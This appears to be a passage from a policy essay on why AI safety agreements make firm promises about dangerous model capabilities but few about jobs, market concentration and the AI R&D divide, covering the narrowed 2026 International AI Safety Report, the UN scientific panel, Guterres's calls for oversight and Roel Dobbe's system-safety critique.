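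The scores are weaker evidence than they look. A frontier safety framework is meant to cover dangers from a company's own models, so a low score for unemployment partly reflects the framework's purpose. Anthropic also received 1.3, above the average of 0.85 for all 21 documents, for a group of risks that includes undue company influence over regulators and concentration among AI developers.

Companies have also made sacrifices for safety, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The kind of sacrifice may matter more than its size. A shared limit on dangerous capabilities slows every developer that accepts it, so a company can agree without falling behind the others. But if the market leader promises to shrink, its competitors gain market share. Competitors can't easily solve this together, because an agreement to divide the market would normally break competition law. Only governments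 can impose limits on market share.

Governments have interests that can discourage them from agreeing to measures. A country with leading AI companies gains tax revenue and influence from their success, and one that hopes to attract data centres has little reason to cap their electricity use. A finance minister may also object to an international promise on income support because the money would come from the national budget.

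Politics affects the wording too. Far more governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration than the Paris Call, but the Paris Call contains firmer promises. Wider agreement may well have led to weaker text, but the leaders of only 20 countries signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and they still mostly asked others to act. The number of signers also can't explain why the Paris Call has a promise on shutdowns and nothing on jobs.

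The political explanation is stronger when it considers what countries disagree about. Nobody wants AI that no one can control, so even rivals can agree on the aim of preventing it. Decisions about jobs, markets and access to chips, however, create winners and losers. Hung and colleagues suggested that this may explain the thin coverage in federal documents, because it is harder to agree on who should gain and who should bear the burden. The AI R&D divide is a partial exception. It also raises the question of who pays, yet governments wrote more about it than about any other systemic risk, and some funding followed. But donors decided for themselves how much to give, so agreeing did not require them to spend much.

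Where a measure would be carried out best explains which promises companies made, while conflicting interests best explain why governments did not add the missing ones. This is an inference from published texts. The final declaration does not record proposals that a delegation rejected, so only the negotiators know whether anyone suggested, for example, a fund for displaced workers.

### A narrower second edition

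The series of reports that described the six risks has narrowed its scope since the gap first appeared. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues covered only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Of the original six, only labour-market disruption kept its own chapter. The edition's other systemic risk, to human autonomy, was not a separate subject before. The discussion of it covers early evidence that people who rely on AI tools may think less critically and trust the answers too readily. It also covers AI companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

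In a footnote, the experts named bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they had left out. The footnote omits market concentration and the AI R&D divide, which had also lost their sections. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviews challenges including the concentration of power, but the edition has no chapter on the subject.

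The experts made the change after a long consultation and gave two reasons for it. First, a careful assessment is most useful where scientists understand least, because the evidence dilemma is worst there. Second, they wanted to complement the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would consider broader effects.

The report's narrower coverage cannot have caused the gap, because governments had already made their unequal promises at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. It could make the gap last longer, because officials can no longer find current evidence on AI and water use in the report the summits commissioned. Although the experts covered fewer risks, they looked further beyond developers for remedies, adding a chapter on building societal resilience that covers stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats.

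### Does the UN panel fill the gap?

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in 2025 with a scientific and non-political mandate, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel has 40 members. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Mila's announcement. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report series, which narrowed its scope. The panel is supposed to cover the rest, and having Bengio in both roles should make the work easier to divide.

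The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). According to UN News (2026), its subjects include economic implications, security, the environment, human rights, democracy, autonomy and child safety. Several of these are subjects that the 2026 edition dropped. Market concentration and copyright are not on that list, though either could come up under economic implications, and privacy could come up under human rights.

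The panel also warned that countries would not share the benefits of AI fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, skills and international cooperation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. But the panel's report is only 59 pages long, while the first International AI Safety Report had almost 300. The United Nations expects a comprehensive version in 2027.

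Even a complete assessment would not supply the missing measures, because the panel, like the International AI Safety Report, provides evidence and leaves decisions to governments. At the launch, António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," and told governments not to wait.

UN Secretary-General Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to the summary of the proposal in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

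The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks. He said the companies that build these systems must also be accountable, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The comparison is more useful for model safety than for unemployment, because aviation regulators check whether an aircraft is safe to fly but have no say in whether an airline dismisses its staff.

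The Bridgetown meeting connected safety with one of the six systemic risks, the AI R&D divide. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. They also issued a Call to Action that urges more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The call rates as "studied or advised" on the coverage scale because it urges others to invest without committing anyone to a sum.

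Guterres has no power to impose a framework, and governments had barely begun to respond by early December. Within the AI industry, people linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX wanted slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A framework that starts with tests and oversight would probably follow the existing pattern of firm rules for models and little on jobs or markets.

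### Should safety agreements cover these risks?

One view is that safety agreements should leave these risks to the institutions that already handle them. Safety negotiators have none of these institutions' powers and little of their expertise. Labour ministries pay benefits and can test wage insurance. Competition authorities can demand documents and take companies to court. Development banks know how to finance power lines and internet connections, which many countries need before AI is of much use to them.

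Adding more subjects could also weaken an agreement. Suppose 20 countries are ready to sign an agreement on common tests for dangerous models, but eight of them reject any international rule on employment. If the agreement has to cover both, those eight will either refuse to sign or insist on vaguer wording, and that may weaken the tests too.

Existing law partly supports this view, because the strongest measures on privacy, copyright and shared suppliers came from authorities with their own legal powers.

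Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology takes the opposing view in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique published a week after the Report. The paper draws on system safety, a discipline that engineers developed to manage hazards in complex systems. In this tradition, safety is a property of the whole system, including operators, managers, their incentives and the law, so a model can pass every test and still be part of an unsafe system.

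Dobbe complained that the Report's experts had concentrated on technical remedies even though they described competitive pressure and secrecy as causes of risk. Dobbe also complained that they had not explained how they chose the risks or whether the list was complete. The Report did recommend system safety approaches in its section on risk management, but not in its executive summary, where more policymakers would have seen them.

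Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients need attention first, and the system passes its tests. To save money, the hospital dismisses the nurses who used to make these decisions. A fault at the supplier then stops the system for a day, and patients wait too long. The developer can point to the test results. A labour ministry would see only a few dismissals, and a competition authority would see one contract among thousands. Each institution has handled its own part, but none was responsible for checking whether the hospital could cope without the system.

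Assigning each risk to a separate owner does not prevent harm that comes from a combination of risks. Saeri and colleagues described a related danger, in which many actors share responsibility until nobody really holds it. Dobbe's argument on this point is strong.

Dobbe's critique is weaker as a guide to what an international agreement should contain. System safety has worked best for systems with clear boundaries and identifiable operators, such as aircraft and chemical plants, and a labour market has neither. Dobbe also wrote the critique quickly, in time for the Paris summit, and called it a contribution to discussion that was not comprehensive. Dobbe was later an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, which, unlike the previous edition, explained why it covered the risks it did.

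The institutions that already handle jobs, markets and energy are better placed to manage those risks, because only they can carry out most of the measures. But they depend on information that AI companies hold, and safety agreements are a natural way to get companies to share it. Developers could promise to tell financial and health regulators which essential services rely on a model, and to warn those services before a planned shutdown. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* suggests that employers should have to report large changes in their workforce due to AI, much as banks report large exposures to a single borrower. Employers may not know how many of the changes AI caused, so a labour ministry would have to define what counts.
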